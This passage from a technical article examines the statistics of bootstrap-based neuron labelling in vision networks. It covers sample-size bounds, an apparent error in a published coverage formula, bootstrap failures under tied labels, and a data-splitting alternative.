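Some split votes are also harmless. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, neuron 2 of a ResNet-50 layer was labelled "merchandising" once, "slogan" once and "signage" twice. Neuron 20 was labelled "sculpture" once, "reptiles" once and "python" twice. They conclude that labels become more accurate with more photographs, though they show only a few examples. A python is a reptile, so a set of labels containing "python" and "reptiles" is less uncertain than one containing "python" and "sculpture".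 Adding up the votes for related labels would show this difference.

The 100 resamples add less time than you might expect, because the network has to process each photograph only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base with 1,198 concepts, computing activations took 211.7 seconds and resampling added 64.7 seconds, or about 30%. Memory use rose by about 15%. With a list of 20,000 words, resampling took 348.7 seconds, longer than the 277.6 seconds for the activations. Yan and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP-Dissect's own score, which is slow to compute for long lists.

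### How many photographs the right label needs

Corollary 3.2 of Yan and colleagues concerns a single search on the original dataset. It assumes a finite list of concepts and independent inputs from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

population score of the chosen label ≥ population score of the best label − 2r

where r is the error bound that holds for all concepts on the list at once. The chosen label's population score may be r lower than its sample score, and the best label's may be r higher than its own. Since the chosen label had the highest sample score, it can trail the best label by at most 2r.

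For the dog neuron and 1,198 concepts, r can be as large as 0.16, so 2r is 0.33. This exceeds the neuron's IoU, so the corollary gives no useful guarantee here. Even a useful guarantee would only ensure that the label scores well, not that it is the right one, and "leash" would satisfy it almost as well as "dog".

To guarantee the label, one more assumption is necessary. If the best label leads every other by a margin Δ, and 2r is smaller than Δ, the search must choose it. Setting 2r equal to Δ in the formula for IoU, precision, recall or accuracy gives

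n = 2 × ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / Δ²

For a margin of 0.05, 1,198 concepts and 95% confidence, the required sample size is n = 2 × 10.78 / 0.0025, or about 8,600 photographs. For IoU, only photographs in the union count towards this number, and the dog neuron's union is at least 2% of all photographs.

| Margin | Effective inputs | Photographs, if the union is 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,200 | 108,000 |
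| 0.05 | 8,600 | 431,000 |
| 0.02 | 54,000 | 2.7 million |

These numbers are conservative, because the bound allows for the worst case and ignores the errors that labels share. In the paired comparison with 10,000 photographs, "dog" scored 0.05 higher than "dog's tail", a difference of three standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 1,197 alternative labels would require 3.9 standard errors. The same observed difference would reach that threshold with about 17,000 photographs, if the other differences were estimated as precisely as this one.

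### The guarantee for the prediction set

Theorem 4.1 of Yan and colleagues is meant to give the probability that the prediction set contains the right label. It again assumes that the right label is on the list and leads every other label by Δ. It defines p as an upper bound on the probability that one search chooses a wrong label, so p is the value of δ at which 2r equals Δ.

The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the guarantee. The right one follows from the first step of the proof. If the right label is outside the set, every vote inside the set is for a wrong label, so at least t of the K votes are wrong. If the votes were independent, the probability that the set contains the right label would therefore be at least the probability of fewer than t wrong votes:

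Σ (from i = 0 to t − 1) (K choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(K − i)

The published sum in the main text stops at K − k − 1 wrong votes, where K is the total number of votes and k is the number of votes in the set. With K = 100 and k = 95, it stops at 4 wrong votes when it should stop at 94. The appendix uses the same limits but swaps p and 1 − p, because an intermediate step sums the wrong tail of the distribution.

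| Error rate of one search, p | Main text | Appendix | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 0.50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The formula in the main text gives a weaker guarantee as the set holds more of the votes, and none when it holds all of them. The formula in the appendix gives a stronger guarantee as the labelling gets worse. Yan and colleagues had not posted a revision of their December 2025 paper by February 2026, and their project page didn't mention a correction in June 2026.

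A more serious problem is that the corrected formula still assumes independent votes. The proof treats each vote as a search on a new dataset from the population, but all the bootstrap datasets come from the same photographs. If those photographs happen to favour "leash", most of the resamples will too. Under the corrected formula, raising K from 100 to 10,000 would bring the guarantee for p = 0.90 almost to 1, even though the researcher would have no new photographs.

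When two labels are equally good, the bootstrap votes can still strongly favour one of them. The bootstrap differences are centred on d, the difference between the labels' sample scores, rather than on the true difference of zero. The first label therefore gets a share of about Φ(d / s) of the votes, where s is the standard error of d and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Because d / s varies from sample to sample like a standard normal variable, that share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In about one dataset in ten, one of the two labels gets more than 95% of the votes.

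Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that when populations are tied or nearly tied, the bootstrap distribution of their ranks doesn't converge as the sample grows. Using resamples smaller than the original sample can fix this for exact ties, because the noise in each resample then outweighs the differences between sample scores. But the researcher has to choose the resample size, and the method can still fail for near-ties.

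With only two candidates, the prediction set works reasonably well. It leaves out the right label only if the other gets at least 95% of the votes, which happens at most about 5% of the time. With more candidates, it can miss the right label much more often. Suppose ten labels have nearly equal population scores, the right one is slightly ahead, and their errors are normal and equally correlated. In a typical dataset, the votes split roughly 44, 22, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 percent, so the first six labels make up the set. The right label is almost as likely as any other to be among the four left out, so the set contains it only about 60% of the time.

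The corrected formula would give a guarantee of 94% in this case, because one search picks the right label about 10% of the time and p is therefore 0.90. That guarantee would be justified with independent datasets, because the right label would get about ten votes and the set can leave out at most five votes.

A large margin makes the set more reliable but also hardly needed. For a margin of 0.05 and 1,198 concepts, the formula for p gives a value above 1, which is uninformative, until there are about 6,200 effective inputs. At 8,600 effective inputs, p is 0.05, so one search on the original dataset already finds the right label with 95% probability. A concept prediction set is therefore useful for describing how much the label varies between resamples, but holding 95% of the votes doesn't mean it has a 95% probability of containing the right label.

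### Testing each label against one rival

Data splitting can produce a set with a better-founded guarantee. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, construct a confidence set for the best of many candidates. Applied to labels, their procedure tests each one as follows:

1. On one half of the photographs, find the strongest rival, the highest-scoring label other than the one under test.
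2. On the other half, compute the paired difference between the rival's score and the label's score.
3. Remove the label if the rival leads by more than 1.645 standard errors. Otherwise keep it in the set.

If the label under test is the best one, no rival is truly better, so the test removes it at most about 5% of the time in large samples. This limit needs no Bonferroni correction for the number of labels, because the best label is compared with only one rival, chosen on separate data. The limit also holds when candidates are tied or strongly dependent, both of which are common among concept labels.

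Suppose both halves of the dog photographs have the same proportions as the whole. The strongest rival to "leash" is "dog", which leads by 0.01, less than the 0.04 needed to remove "leash". "Dog's tail" trails "dog" by 0.05, more than the 0.038 needed to remove it. The set again contains "dog" and "leash".

Kim and Ramdas prove their result for averages, such as accuracy. IoU is a ratio, so a researcher would have to use the standard error of the paired difference in IoU, an extension the theorem doesn't cover. Each step also uses only half the photographs, which makes wrong labels harder to remove.

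### Stable labels that are wrong

A label can win every vote and still be wrong, because resampling, like data splitting, preserves any fault shared by the whole dataset, such as a missing concept. The score can also consistently favour the wrong label. For example, a method that uses precision, which fails the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, might choose "animal" for a dog neuron every time. Even a method that labelled every neuron "sky" would be perfectly stable. Comparing methods can reveal mistakes that resampling within one method can't. On ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues found that CLIP-Dissect connected neuron 89 with "birding", which Network Dissection missed.

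Resampling also leaves each photograph unaltered, so it does not test whether small changes to the images would change the label. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* reports that adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 to the probing images changed the labels of up to 28% of neurons in deeper layers. A researcher can test for this by relabelling the neuron on slightly altered copies of the photographs. If the label changes, the high vote share applied only to the unaltered images.

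A sparse-autoencoder feature may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary more. Bootstrap Explanation holds the feature fixed, so it can show that "dog" is a stable label for one feature, but not that another training run would produce a dog feature.
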